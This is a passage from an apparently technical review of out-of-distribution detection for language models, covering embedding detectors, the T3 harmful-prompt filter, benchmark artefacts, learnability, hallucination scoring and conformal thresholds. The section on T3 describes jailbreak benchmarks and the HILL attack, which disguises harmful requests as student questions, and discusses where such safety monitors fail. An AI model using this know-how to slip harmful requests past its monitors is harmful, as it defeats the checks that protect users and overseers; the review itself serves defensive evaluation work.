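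Xiao and Fan also compared embeddings with prompts on the same texts. They prompted the chat versions of Mistral 7B and LLaMA-3 8B with 100 in-domain texts and ten new texts at a time, and asked for an anomaly score between 0 and 1 for each new text. The average AUROC over the 12 tests was 55.9% for Mistral and 54.6% for LLaMA-3. Nearest neighbours on Mistral embeddings reached 79.2%, using 1,000 in-domain texts.

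Sentiment was the exception. On short review sentences from SST-2, the prompted models scored 82.1% and 80.9%, while no embedding method in this comparison exceeded 55.6%. A language model can apparently detect that the examples are all favourable and judge new inputs by that rule, which a distance-based method cannot do.

The prompted models' low average may understate what current models can do. LLaMA-3 scored exactly 50.0% on three tests, as it would if it gave every text the same score, so it may not have followed the instructions. Both models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones would probably do better.

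### Are harmful prompts out of distribution?

If the in-domain data contain only safe prompts, a detector could in principle block harmful prompts without having seen any. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) propose such a detector, T3, in *Trust The Typical*. They argue that a prompt designed to make a model misbehave has to deviate from ordinary language, so a good embedding should place it away from safe prompts.

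T3 uses three separate text encoders, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, BGE-M3 and E5-Large-v2, so it doesn't need access to the hidden states of the assistant it protects. It scales every vector to length 1. For each encoder, it then compares a test prompt y with a reference set of m safe prompts. Around every safe prompt it draws a ball that reaches to that prompt's k-th nearest neighbour among the other safe prompts. Around y it draws a ball that reaches to y's k-th nearest neighbour among the other test prompts. This gives four numbers:

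- precision is 1 if y lies in at least one safe prompt's ball, and 0 otherwise;
- density is the share of the safe prompts' balls that contain y, divided by k;
- recall is the share of safe prompts that lie in y's ball;
- coverage is 1 if y's ball contains at least one safe prompt, and 0 otherwise.

T3 uses three encoders to compute 12 numbers for each prompt. It fits either a mixture of Gaussians or a one-class SVM to the numbers for safe prompts, and flags prompts whose numbers fit that model badly.

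#### The score depends on the other test prompts

Recall and coverage are unusual in that the ball around y depends on which other prompts are in the test set. Suppose each prompt is a single number, k = 1, the safe prompts lie at 0, 1, 2 and 3, and a harmful prompt y lies at 10. If the only other test prompt is a safe one at 2.5, the ball around y has a radius of 7.5 and contains the safe prompt at 3, so coverage is 1. If the test set also contains a second harmful prompt at 10.1, the radius shrinks to 0.1 and coverage falls to 0. This makes y look more anomalous, although neither it nor the safe prompts have changed.

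A test set full of similar harmful texts therefore makes each of them easier to detect. A live system that receives one harmful message among thousands of ordinary ones lacks this advantage. On four test sets, Ganguly and colleagues found that the full method had an FPR95 between 0.1% and 1.6%. With only precision and density, which don't depend on other test prompts, FPR95 was between 20.8% and 34.9%. The second range is probably the better guide to how T3 would handle isolated prompts.

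They also tried replacing the balls with ellipsoids fitted to each prompt's neighbours, which would have made the distances more like the Mahalanobis distance. The ellipsoids became so elongated in these high-dimensional spaces that detection fell close to chance.

#### What does the reported false positive rate measure?

Ganguly and colleagues describe FPR95 as the share of safe prompts that the detector flags when it catches 95% of harmful ones, but their reported figures seem to be the share of harmful prompts that it accepts when it accepts 95% of safe ones. On OR-Bench, a test of excessive refusals, the two versions of T3 have an FPR95 of 22.17% and 25.17%. These percentages correspond to 133 and 151 of the test's 600 harmful prompts, but no whole number of its 1,500 safe prompts gives either figure.

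On that reading, the false-alarm rate is fixed at 5%, and the claimed reduction in false positives of up to 40 times is a reduction in missed harmful prompts, so it doesn't follow that T3 cuts excessive refusals by 75%. The OR-Bench test also gave T3 an advantage by using 3,500 of OR-Bench's own safe prompts as reference data. The test therefore doesn't show how often T3 would reject such borderline prompts if the developer had collected only ordinary ones.

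#### Results on toxic text

The safe prompts in the main tests were about 40,000 instructions and questions from public collections such as Alpaca and Dolly. The harmful texts in six of the tests came from collections of toxic or hateful language, much of it from social media. The baselines in the table are Perspective (an online service that rates the toxicity of comments), PolyGuard (a model trained to recognise harmful prompts), and the nearest-neighbour distance on one of T3's encoders.

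| FPR95, % (lower is better) | T3, one-class SVM | Perspective | PolyGuard | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | 17.2 | 14.1 | 54.5 | 87.9 |
| Davidson | 3.5 | 10.7 | 22.2 | 94.3 |
| HASOC | 18.6 | 40.6 | 52.1 | 82.4 |
| HatEval | 4.1 | 40.7 | 25.9 | 80.6 |
| OffensEval | 2.0 | 51.7 | 53.2 | 90.0 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 16.7 | 51.1 | 53.8 | 83.0 |

T3 has the lowest rate on five of the six tests. On OffensEval, it reduces the rate about 26-fold compared with Perspective. The headline figure of a 37-fold reduction over the best baseline is larger because it compares T3 with DuoGuard, another trained safety model, which missed 75.2%.

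A more serious problem is that the safe and toxic texts come from different kinds of sources. An instruction such as a request for a recipe differs from a social media post in form as well as content, so these are cross-corpus tests. T3 might also flag a friendly post about football, but the results include no harmless posts from the same sources as the toxic texts to test this.

#### Results on harmful requests

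This difference in form is much smaller when the harmful test prompts are also requests to an assistant. The next table compares T3 and PolyGuard with a plain Mahalanobis distance on embeddings.

| AUROC, % | T3, one-class SVM | PolyGuard | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 95.8 | 86.7 | 27.2 |
| BeaverTails | 60.8 | 80.7 | 25.2 |
| HarmBench | 81.0 | 86.0 | 41.5 |
| JailbreakBench | 86.2 | 79.0 | 53.6 |
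| MaliciousInstruct | 75.9 | 85.0 | 22.4 |
| XSTest | 58.0 | 80.1 | 22.9 |

T3 does better than PolyGuard on AdvBench and JailbreakBench and worse on the other four benchmarks. Its FPR95 ranges from 17.3% on AdvBench to 87.6% on BeaverTails and XSTest, so it misses most harmful requests on those two.

The Mahalanobis column contradicts the premise more directly. On five of the six tests the AUROC is below 50%, so harmful requests tend to lie closer to the centre of the safe data than safe prompts do. On MaliciousInstruct, the harmful prompt has the lower anomaly score in about 78% of harmful-safe pairs. Many harmful requests are probably short, plain sentences, while a broad collection of safe prompts includes long and unusual ones. Harm alone doesn't make a prompt atypical, although T3's better results show that other measures can partly separate harmful prompts from safe ones.

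Ganguly and colleagues tested the methods on hh-rlhf, a collection of paired assistant responses in which people marked the one they preferred, treating the preferred responses as safe and the rejected ones as harmful. No method did significantly better than chance. The two responses in a pair can differ by a single word, and the preferred ones often contain profanity. They conclude that the approach needs a carefully chosen safe collection. They say that the safe prompts in their main tests contain nothing toxic, but their appendix lists hh-rlhf as one source.

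They counter that T3 can still catch attacks disguised as innocent questions. In the HILL attack, someone rewrites a harmful request as a student's question, such as a request for help with a chemical reaction. With 1,250 safe prompts from Dolly as reference data, T3 reached an AUROC of 98% and missed 2 of 46 HILL prompts. But the test contains no comparable questions from real students, so T3 may have detected the student-like phrasing rather than the harmful intent.

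#### Larger encoders

Ganguly and colleagues also repeated the toxicity tests with embedding models of 4 and 8 billion parameters. One baseline was a mixture of eight Gaussians with a shared covariance matrix, which is similar to the Mahalanobis distance but needs no labels. Its average AUROC over the six tests rose from 66.5% with the original 0.6-billion-parameter encoder to 71.1% with the 4-billion one and 73.6% with the 8-billion one. Larger Qwen3 models also did better on CLINC150, and these results extend that finding to models twice the size.

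T3, by contrast, did worse with the larger models. With the one-class SVM, its average AUROC fell from 97.9% with the original three encoders to 90.2% with the 4-billion-parameter model and 92.2% with the 8-billion-parameter model, possibly because a single encoder replaced the three. T3 may therefore work better with several small encoders than with one large one.

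## How far can the benchmark scores be trusted, and why does detection fail?

A detector can score well on cross-corpus tests, as on T3's tests on toxic text, by picking up surface cues such as differences in length, punctuation, capitalisation and spacing, regardless of what the texts mean.

### Surface cues in the SST test

*Holistic Sentence Embeddings for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) reports that the in-domain film-review sentences in the SST test average 19 tokens, compared with 13 for Multi30K, 21 for SNLI, 48 for RTE and 289 for 20 Newsgroups. Each of these last four corpora supplies a quarter of the OOD texts, so a detector that measured only length would have an AUROC of (100 + 50 + 50 + 50)/4 = 62.5% if it ranked every newsgroup post above every review sentence and did no better than chance on the other three corpora.

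Vocabulary is a stronger clue to an input's domain. Xu and colleagues' word-frequency baseline reached an AUROC of 78.0% on SST. With token averaging, 11 of BERT's 12 layers and 11 of RoBERTa's scored lower.

Spacing may matter too. One review sentence begins "there 's no disguising this", with a space before the 's, because the treebank separates words from punctuation. BERT's tokeniser separates them in any text, which removes the difference. RoBERTa's tokeniser encodes spaces, so "there's" and "there 's" become different sequences of tokens. This could be one reason frozen RoBERTa gets nearly perfect scores on SST, but Xu and colleagues did not test the effect of spacing, length or punctuation. With plain Euclidean distances, RoBERTa scored 99.5% on SST and 56.9% on CLINC150, so whatever separates the corpora is almost no help in recognising a new intent.

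Researchers in neighbouring fields have started to control for such cues. *Beyond Surface Cues* (2026) presents a test for telling machine-written Korean text from human writing. Prompting the language models for suitable lengths and human-like punctuation still left differences, so the researchers adjusted the punctuation to match the human texts and dropped texts at random until the classes had similar length distributions. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026), on fake news and sarcasm, points out that holding out part of a dataset can't expose a length cue, because the held-out part contains the same cue. It recommends testing on a second dataset and checking how much of the accuracy depends on length. A comparable check for the SST test would match review sentences with OOD texts of the same length and give both the same spacing and punctuation.

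Tests on images suggest that such controls could change the results considerably. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) collected images of new classes while keeping other differences from ImageNet small. They found that detectors react more to covariate shift, a change in the inputs that leaves their labels the same, than to new classes. Recent detectors brought almost no improvement on new classes alone. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) takes its OOD images from ImageNet's validation set. At the usual threshold, every combination of detector and label-trained model accepted most of these images.

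### A test class left in the in-domain data

Errors in building a test can also make a detector look worse than it is. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026), a single-author preprint, describes a test on scanned documents in which memos served as the OOD class. The detector switches off some of a model's attention heads and measures how the document's vector changes. Its AUROC was 32.6%, far below chance, because the data used to train the model and fit the detector still contained memos. The detector therefore correctly treated them as in-domain. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the model, the detector's AUROC rose to 91.1%, and the AUROC for Mahalanobis distance rose from 55.5% to 93.7%.

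Balachandran proposes a check for this mistake. If a class has leaked, a linear classifier trained on both classes should separate them almost perfectly, while the best label-free detector stays below 65%. In controlled image tests, the check caught 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and raised one false alarm in 32 clean cases. The same contamination can happen in deployment. If a bank collects its in-domain texts from real traffic, some will be off-topic, and the detector will learn to accept more like them.

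### Chance levels of AUIN and AUOUT

Even a sound test can produce misleadingly high scores if one class is much larger than the other. On CLINC150, for example, scoring inputs at random already gives an AUIN of 81.8%.

One can correct for chance by asking how much of the distance from a random score to a perfect one a detector covers:

(score − chance) / (100 − chance).

| Measure on CLINC150 | Chance, % | MDF on frozen BERT, % | Distance covered | MDF on RoBERTa after IMLM and BCAD, % | Distance covered |
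|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 50.0 | 76.7 | 53% | 84.4 | 69% |
| AUIN | 81.8 | 93.4 | 64% | 95.4 | 75% |
| AUOUT | 18.2 | 38.2 | 24% | 59.9 | 51% |

BERT's AUIN of 93.4% looks close to perfect, but its AUOUT covers only a quarter of the distance.

AUOUT also depends on the test set's class balance, even when the detector stays the same. A detector that flags half of the OOD queries and 20% of the in-domain ones would flag 500 OOD and 900 in-domain queries on CLINC150, so 36% of its flags would be correct. If the test had 4,500 OOD queries instead of 1,000, the detector would flag 2,250 of them and the same 900 in-domain ones, and 71% of its flags would be correct. The two classes in SST are close to equal in size, so its AUOUT figures are not comparable with those for CLINC150. OOD inputs may be rarer in real traffic than in either test, which would make each flag less reliable.

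### A failure near the edge of the domain

Xu and colleagues show how three detectors (the word-frequency baseline, a single BERT layer and MDF) handled individual CLINC150 queries. They count a query as accepted if its anomaly score falls in the lowest quarter, and as flagged if it falls in the highest.

All three accepted the OOD query "what oil is best for chicken". The training data include "i need to know how long to cook chicken for", from an intent for cooking times, and "what's the best way to make chicken stir fry", from one for recipes. The oil query has much the same words, grammar and subject as these. It is out of domain only because none of the 150 intents covers it.

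The detectors disagreed about "can you tell me who sells dixie paper plates". The word-frequency baseline accepted it, probably because the training data include a request to buy paper plates, but the two detectors based on hidden states flagged it. Hidden states can thus help detect a different request made in familiar words, but the oil query is too close to supported requests in both wording and meaning.

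The unlabelled queries also don't show which intents are supported. If CLINC150 had included an intent for cooking advice, the oil query would be in-domain, but a frozen model's vectors for the existing queries would not change.

### Is OOD detection learnable?

A better algorithm or more in-domain data may not solve this. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and Liu (2024) continue theoretical work that Fang and other researchers began in 2022. They call detection learnable if some algorithm, given enough in-domain data, comes as close as desired to the best possible detector for every combination of in-domain and OOD distributions under consideration. They derive a necessary condition for learnability and prove that in several settings no algorithm can meet this standard.

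The easiest case to understand is one where the same text can come from both distributions. Suppose the message "how do I cancel it?" makes up 10% of a bank's in-domain messages, and half of all incoming messages are OOD. There are two possible situations:

- The message also makes up 30% of OOD messages. Accepting it causes errors on 15% of all traffic and rejecting it on 5%, so the best detector rejects it.
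- The message never occurs among OOD messages. Rejecting it still causes errors on 5% of traffic and accepting it causes none, so the best detector accepts it.

The in-domain data are identical in both situations. An algorithm that uses only these data has to make the same decision in both, and more in-domain data won't help.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) shows that detection can be unlearnable even when the in-domain and OOD distributions have no inputs in common. One intuition is that a finite sample never shows exactly where the in-domain region ends, and OOD inputs may lie just outside it. Several of the settings shown to be unlearnable become learnable under a weaker guarantee, which allows the amount of data needed to vary from case to case.

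These theorems rule out a method that works for every possible kind of OOD input, but not one that works well for the inputs a particular system receives. Fang and colleagues note that some conditions of their impossibility theorems may not hold in practice.

### Why low density doesn't mean out of domain

Many detectors in effect flag texts from regions where in-domain texts are rare. But the density of in-domain texts, p(x), doesn't necessarily follow the distinctions a developer cares about. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of in-domain data with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common overall, each dog breed is on average 100 times rarer than each cat breed. A density threshold would flag dogs long before cats, although both are in-domain and the developer may only want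 to detect other animals.

Even a perfect model of the in-domain density may not give the best detector. Li and colleagues take in-domain data from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and OOD data from one with mean 2 and the same variance. The true in-domain density ranks points by their distance from 0, so −2 and 2 count as equally abnormal, and the AUROC is 85.5%. If a model wrongly places the mean far to the left, it ranks points by how far right they lie, and the AUROC rises to 92.1%. But if the OOD data had been centred on −2 instead, the wrong model's AUROC would be only 7.9%. Which score works best depends on where the OOD inputs are, and that can't be learned from the in-domain data.

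In many dimensions, the point of highest density can itself be highly unusual. For a standard Gaussian distribution in d dimensions, the density at distance r from the centre is proportional to exp(−r²/2), which is highest at r = 0. But the space available at distance r grows as r^(d−1), so the probability of finding a point at that distance is proportional to

r^(d−1) · exp(−r²/2).

This peaks at r = √(d−1), close to √d. With BERT's 768 dimensions, √d is about 27.7, and about 95% of points lie between 26.3 and 29.1 from the centre. This thin shell is called the typical set. Almost no points lie near the centre, even though the density there is about 10¹⁶⁷ times higher than on the shell.

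Unlike ReSCOPED, the Mahalanobis distance doesn't flag points inside the shell. A text with a squared distance of 300 would be almost 12 standard deviations below the in-domain average, but it would score as exceptionally normal.

Li and colleagues object that typicality is an arbitrary choice too, because it depends on what one measures. The vector whose 768 coordinates are all 1 has length √768, so it lies on the shell and looks typical. But its coordinates average 1, while for in-domain points this average stays near 0, with a standard deviation of only 0.036. By that measure, the vector is almost 28 standard deviations from the in-domain mean. The centre, by contrast, looks abnormal by length but normal by average coordinate.

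### Do detectors answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues mainly argue that detectors built on models trained to classify in-domain data don't directly measure whether an input comes from another distribution. A detector that uses the model's hidden states measures whether the input's features are far from those of the training data, while one that uses the model's confidence measures whether the model is unsure which class to choose.

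Nothing in its training makes a classifier learn features that don't help separate its own classes. Li and colleagues trained one on photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used dogs as OOD data. The dogs' vectors overlapped almost completely with the cats', and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7%.

Even when the useful features are present, a detector has to find them among many irrelevant ones. Li and colleagues used OOD examples to choose the feature directions that best separated ImageNet photographs from images of new classes. This raised the Mahalanobis distance's AUROC by more than 10 points on average. The same directions made detection worse for other OOD collections, so a developer couldn't choose them in advance.

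The objection about missing features applies less to frozen language models, because predicting words requires much broader information than separating three classes. The title of the conference version, *Position* (2025), limits the criticism to supervised classifiers. The objection about irrelevant features still applies to label-free detectors. Balachandran gives the example of a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on newsgroup posts, with the group about Macintosh hardware left out. Detectors that used only in-domain data had AUROCs between 51% and 60% on posts from that group, but a linear classifier trained with OOD examples reached 88.2%. The model's representations contained information that could separate these posts, but the in-domain data gave no way to identify which part of it to use.

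Li and colleagues also report that detection on one image model steadily improved as they made the covariance matrix more like the identity matrix, which moves the score towards Euclidean distance. With frozen BERT on CLINC150, however, the Mahalanobis distance did far better than the Euclidean one, so neither distance is right for every representation.

Perhaps the strongest reply is that representations have improved enough for simple detectors to work well. Barkley and colleagues used photographs from CIFAR-100 as in-domain data and CIFAR-10, a similar collection with different classes, as OOD data. With a frozen DINOv3 model and no labels, ReSCOPED reached an AUROC of 94.3%, close to the scores of earlier models fine-tuned with labels. Their CLINC150 results with Qwen3 improved with model size. Li and colleagues accept that broader pre-training generally helps, but found that any detector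 using features from the largest model they tested would still make some errors. On a difficult set of new classes, even a linear classifier trained with OOD examples scored more than 5 points below a perfect AUROC.

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Barkley and colleagues measured performance on particular OOD data, while Li and colleagues argue that such results can't guarantee performance on other data. Li and colleagues recommend estimating the probability that an input comes from another distribution, which requires some assumption about that distribution. Zhang and colleagues make such an assumption in their likelihood ratio, where they use the original language model to represent OOD text.

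### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

A developer may care more about whether the system will handle an input correctly than about where the input comes from. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) distinguishes two cases in which an input's origin is a misleading guide to correctness. A detector makes the system less useful when it flags an OOD input that the model handles correctly. It also lets errors through when it accepts in-domain inputs that the model gets wrong, which can be catastrophic in a safety-critical system.

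Both cases occur in the experiments described earlier. The film-review classifier was slightly more accurate on Yelp reviews than on film reviews, so flagging the Yelp reviews would have prevented few errors. The BERT classifier tested by Larson and colleagues misclassified 3.8% of supported CLINC150 queries, or about 171 of the 4,500 in the test set. A perfect OOD detector would accept all of these misclassified queries because they are in-domain.

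The distinction also affects how to interpret a language experiment by Li and colleagues. They used BART, a transformer, trained on the Multi-NLI dataset to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. With SNLI as OOD data, confidence-based detectors had an FPR95 between 95.0% and 95.7%, so they failed to tell the two datasets apart. But SNLI uses the same three labels, and BART may well have classified many of its sentence pairs correctly. A monitor meant to prevent wrong answers should accept those pairs.

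The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) brings the two aims closer by offering an alternative definition of OOD detection as finding inputs to which the model "cannot or does not want to generalize". Methods developed for one aim may still not suit the other. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several studies in which methods designed for OOD detection did poorly at detecting a model's own failures.

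Language models also make mistakes for reasons unrelated to familiarity. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) lists unfamiliar prompts as one of several causes of error. A model may give the wrong answer when asked whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, because the question is rare in its training data. It may also repeat a common falsehood from that data, or fail at a task that is too hard to compute, such as decrypting a message without the key.

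### Detecting hallucinations with OOD scores

*From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026) adapts two out-of-distribution scores to detect wrong answers. It counts any incorrect response as a hallucination. The method treats the generation of each token as classification over the vocabulary. The model gives each token c in the vocabulary a logit w_cᵀz + b_c, where z is the final hidden state, and normally chooses the token ĉ with the highest logit.

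Their first score, NCI, measures how closely the hidden state points in the direction of the chosen token's weights:

‖w_ĉ‖ · cos(w_ĉ, z − μ).

Here μ is an estimate of the average hidden state in the model's training data. The second score, fDBD, measures how far z would have to move before the model preferred another token c:

|(w_ĉ − w_c)ᵀz + b_ĉ − b_c| / (‖w_ĉ − w_c‖ · ‖z − μ‖).

The method averages this over the alternative tokens. For both scores, it then averages over all tokens in the response. Low values indicate a likely error.

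Computing μ from the full training data is impractical, so Liu and colleagues use the point where the logits vary least across the vocabulary. For Llama-3.2, which has no b terms, this is the origin. The table shows results on common-sense questions (CSQA) and mathematics questions (GSM8K and AQuA). In each row, the "best rival" is the best of ten existing methods, some of which generate several answers and compare them.

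| AUROC for detecting wrong answers, % | Perplexity | Best rival | NCI | fDBD, all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 (3 billion), CSQA | 63.2 | 66.0 | 66.1 | 68.2 |
| Llama-3.2, GSM8K | 69.6 | 74.3 | 76.3 | 75.6 |
| Llama-3.2, AQuA | 72.9 | 72.9 | 74.4 | 75.8 |
| Qwen-2.5 (7 billion), CSQA | 61.9 | 68.0 | 71.6 | 71.5 |
| Qwen-2.5, GSM8K | 71.5 | 76.2 | 75.8 | 77.2 |
| Qwen-2.5, AQuA | 71.7 | 74.2 | 78.2 | 77.1 |

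fDBD beats the best rival in every row, but only by 1.0 to 3.5 points. AQuA has just 254 questions, so the differences there could be due to chance. Limiting fDBD to the most likely alternative tokens added at most 1.1 points. Both scores add little to the cost of generating an answer, but Liu and colleagues say that their advantage can shrink on datasets such as TriviaQA, where answers are only a few tokens long.

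An AUROC below 80% leaves many wrong answers undetected at any reasonable false-alarm rate. The results also don't show that unfamiliar questions cause the errors, because neither score compares the question with a collection of in-domain texts. Both measure something closer to the model's confidence in each token. In one test with Llama-3.2, Liu and colleagues used in-domain data by replacing the origin with the average hidden state from CSQA's training questions. NCI's AUROC fell from 66.1% to 62.8%, slightly below perplexity's.

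## What does it take to run such a detector in deployment?

Benchmarks supply the in-domain data and need no threshold for AUROC. In deployment, the developer has to provide both and decide what the system does with a flagged input. With a single Mahalanobis distance, the procedure is as follows:

1. Collect in-domain texts, preferably from real traffic, covering every kind of request the system supports. Remove duplicates and any texts that don't belong.
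2. Choose a frozen model and a pooling method. If the developer runs the assistant's own weights, its hidden states are already available.
3. Set aside a random part of the texts. Estimate the mean and the regularised covariance matrix from the rest.
4. Score the held-out texts and set the threshold from their scores.
5. Decide whether the system should refuse a flagged input, ask the user to rephrase, or pass it to a person or another model.
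6. Record the scores in use, have someone review a sample of inputs, and refit the detector when legitimate use changes.

MDF needs a further part of the data to learn how to combine the layers.

### Why does the threshold need held-out texts?

New in-domain texts tend to score higher than the texts used to fit the detector. For Gaussian vectors, we can derive the size of the difference.

Let C be the sample covariance matrix of n training vectors with d coordinates, with n − 1 as the divisor. The squared distances of the training texts add up to

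∑ᵢ (zᵢ − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (zᵢ − μ) = Tr(C⁻¹ ∑ᵢ (zᵢ − μ)(zᵢ − μ)ᵀ) = Tr(C⁻¹ (n − 1) C) = (n − 1) d,

so their average is d(n − 1)/n.

Errors in the estimated covariance matrix C and the estimated mean both raise the expected distance of a new text. C underestimates some variances, and inverting it magnifies those errors. For Gaussian data, C⁻¹ is on average (n − 1)/(n − d − 2) times the inverse of the true covariance matrix. The error in the mean multiplies the expected squared distance by a further 1 + 1/n. The expected squared distance is d times both factors, and dividing it by the training average gives (n + 1)/(n − d − 2). With BERT's 768 coordinates and 15,000 training texts, this ratio is 15,001/14,230, or about 1.05. With 2,000 texts, it is 2,001/1,230, or about 1.63.

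Even the 5% excess matters, because squared distances in so many dimensions vary little between texts. The last column below shows the false-alarm rate if the developer sets the threshold to accept 95% of the training texts.

| Coordinates | Training texts | Excess distance of new texts | False alarms on new in-domain texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 (BERT) | 15,000 | 5% | about 30% |
| 768 (BERT) | 2,000 | 63% | nearly 100% |
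| 2,560 (Qwen3-4B) | 15,000 | 21% | nearly 100% |

These figures assume Gaussian vectors and no regularisation, so real rates will differ. Using held-out texts solves the problem without these assumptions, because their scores contain the same estimation error as the scores of new inputs.

*Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Balachandran, 2026) tested image, text and document models with a target of 10% false alarms. Thresholds set on training data gave 19.4%, while thresholds set on held-out data gave 10.0%. Balachandran attributes the excess to drift between the training and test data. However, the training and test vectors differed in variance after rescaling by the training covariance, and correcting the mean did not help. An overfitted covariance matrix would produce the same pattern without any drift.

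### Conformal p-values

A raw score of 812 means little to the person who has to act on it. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study a way to turn any anomaly score into a probability. With m held-out texts, and with high scores marking unusual inputs, the conformal p-value of a new input x is

p(x) = (1 + number of held-out texts with I(xᵢ) ≥ I(x)) / (m + 1).

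If 12 of 999 held-out texts score at least as high as the input, the input's p-value is (12 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.013. The detector would flag this input at a threshold of 0.05 but accept it at 0.01.

The guarantee is that, for an in-domain input and any chosen level α,

P(p(x) ≤ α) ≤ α.

If the new input comes from the same distribution as the 999 held-out texts, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it has a 5% chance of being among the top 50. The 5% figure holds even if the vectors aren't Gaussian or the score is bad at detecting out-of-domain inputs. However, the developer has to choose the scoring method without using the held-out texts, and the held-out texts and new inputs have to be independent draws from one distribution, which is no longer true if the inputs drift.

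Nothing in the guarantee concerns OOD inputs. A detector that scored every text at random would satisfy it and catch 5% of them.

The guarantee is also an average over possible held-out sets, while a developer usually has only one. Across these sets, the actual false-alarm rate follows a Beta(ℓ, m + 1 − ℓ) distribution, where ℓ is (m + 1)α rounded down. At α = 5%, its standard deviation is 0.7 percentage points with 999 held-out texts and 2.2 points with 99. With 99 texts, an unlucky developer could easily get a rate of 8% or 9%. Bates and colleagues also derive larger p-values that are valid for a chosen share of held-out sets, such as 90%. In their example with 1,000 held-out texts, a p-value of about 0.025 increases to 0.038.

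### How many flags are right?

Suppose a system receives 10,000 inputs, of which 1% are OOD. Its detector accepts 95% of in-domain inputs and, at that threshold, wrongly accepts 30% of OOD inputs. This FPR95 of 30% is better than most same-domain results described earlier. The detector catches 70 of the 100 OOD inputs but also flags 5% of the 9,900 in-domain inputs, which is 495. Only 70 of the 565 flagged inputs, or 12%, are OOD.

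| Share of inputs that are OOD | OOD inputs caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 7 | about 500 | 1% |
| 1% | 70 | 495 | 12% |
| 10% | 700 | 450 | 61% |

A better score helps little at this threshold. Even if the detector caught all 100 OOD inputs, only 17% of its flags would be right. For half its flags to be right while it still caught 70 OOD inputs, it could raise only 70 false alarms, or 0.7% of in-domain inputs. A threshold that strict would catch fewer OOD inputs unless the score also improved.

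If a system processes inputs in batches, a developer can instead control the share of flags that are wrong. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values of N inputs and finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most kq/N, where q is the highest acceptable share of wrong flags. It then flags the k inputs with the smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues prove that this keeps the expected share of wrong flags at or below q, even though all the p-values depend on the same held-out texts.

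The procedure needs many held-out texts when OOD inputs are rare. With 999 held-out texts, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001. For N = 10,000 and q = 10%, the procedure then flags either at least 100 inputs or none, because the p-value threshold for flagging k inputs is k × 0.1/10,000, which reaches 0.001 only at k = 100. With 9,999 held-out texts, it can flag as few as 10.

### What should happen to a flagged input?

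If only 12% of flags are right, refusing every flagged input would turn away about seven legitimate users for each OOD input it stopped. Asking the user to rephrase does less harm when the flag is wrong. A developer could also use two thresholds, asking for clarification when p is between 0.01 and 0.05 and involving a person when p is below 0.01.

A system can also pass flagged inputs to a large language model. *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (2026) compares prompted language models with small fine-tuned classifiers on CLINC150 and other data. The language model caught 85.6% of the out-of-scope queries, while the classifier caught 58.1%. But the language model's median response time was 981 milliseconds, and one call in twenty took more than 1,787 milliseconds. The classifiers took a few milliseconds at most. The paper suggests either using the language model throughout or adding it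 behind a fast classifier when out-of-scope errors would be dangerous.

In the example above, the second model would receive 565 of the 10,000 inputs. At 981 milliseconds each, this adds about 55 milliseconds per input on average. The second model could correct many of the 495 false alarms, but it would not receive the 30 OOD inputs that the detector accepted.

### When can the detector compute its score?

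A decoder-only model first processes the whole prompt, a stage called prefill, and then generates the answer one token at a time. Prefill produces the hidden states the detector needs, so the detector can score the prompt before the model generates anything. Barkley and colleagues propose using the score at this point to reject the prompt or send it elsewhere.

ReSCOPED, a diffusion-based score, added about 5.4 milliseconds in a test using the next-to-last layer of Qwen3-4B on one NVIDIA 4090 graphics card. Training its additional network took two minutes. The Mahalanobis distance, which did about as well on that model, requires only a multiplication by a 2,560 × 2,560 matrix and should be faster.

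A developer who uses a model through an online service usually can't read its hidden states, so they have to run a separate encoder. The T3 detector of Ganguly and colleagues works this way. They built it into vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, and had it check the generated text every 20 tokens. On an NVIDIA H200, this increased the running time by 1.5% for 500 prompts and 6% for 5,000. Much of the encoders' work added no delay because they ran while the main model was generating. These were benchmark runs, so they don't show how the system would behave under uneven live traffic.

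#### Scoring an unfinished prompt

A detector could also score a prompt before it is complete. Barkley and colleagues tried this on CLINC150 queries by averaging the hidden states of all tokens received so far and updating the score after each new token. Early scores were unstable because they averaged only a few tokens. In their in-domain example, the score fell below the threshold only as more words arrived, so a system that acted immediately would have rejected a legitimate query. The score for their out-of-domain example stayed above the threshold for most of the query.

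Some of this uncertainty is unavoidable, because no detector can separate two messages before their wording differs.

Scoring a query after every token also raises the false alarm rate, because each check gives a legitimate query another chance to cross the threshold. Barkley and colleagues fitted ReSCOPED to whole queries and set the threshold at the 99th percentile of in-domain scores, which limits false alarms to about 1% when each query is checked once, after it is complete. One remedy is to convert the scores to p-value-style scores, calibrated separately for each prefix length, then record the highest one that each held-out text reaches and set the threshold from those maxima.

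Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*, combine a conformal threshold on a selected hidden layer with an e-process, a running measure of evidence that stays valid no matter how often one checks it. They report that this method rejects out-of-scope requests to language models better than standard detectors that use the final layer.

### Out-of-domain texts in the in-domain logs

Off-topic messages that end up in the in-domain data affect both the fitted distance and the threshold.

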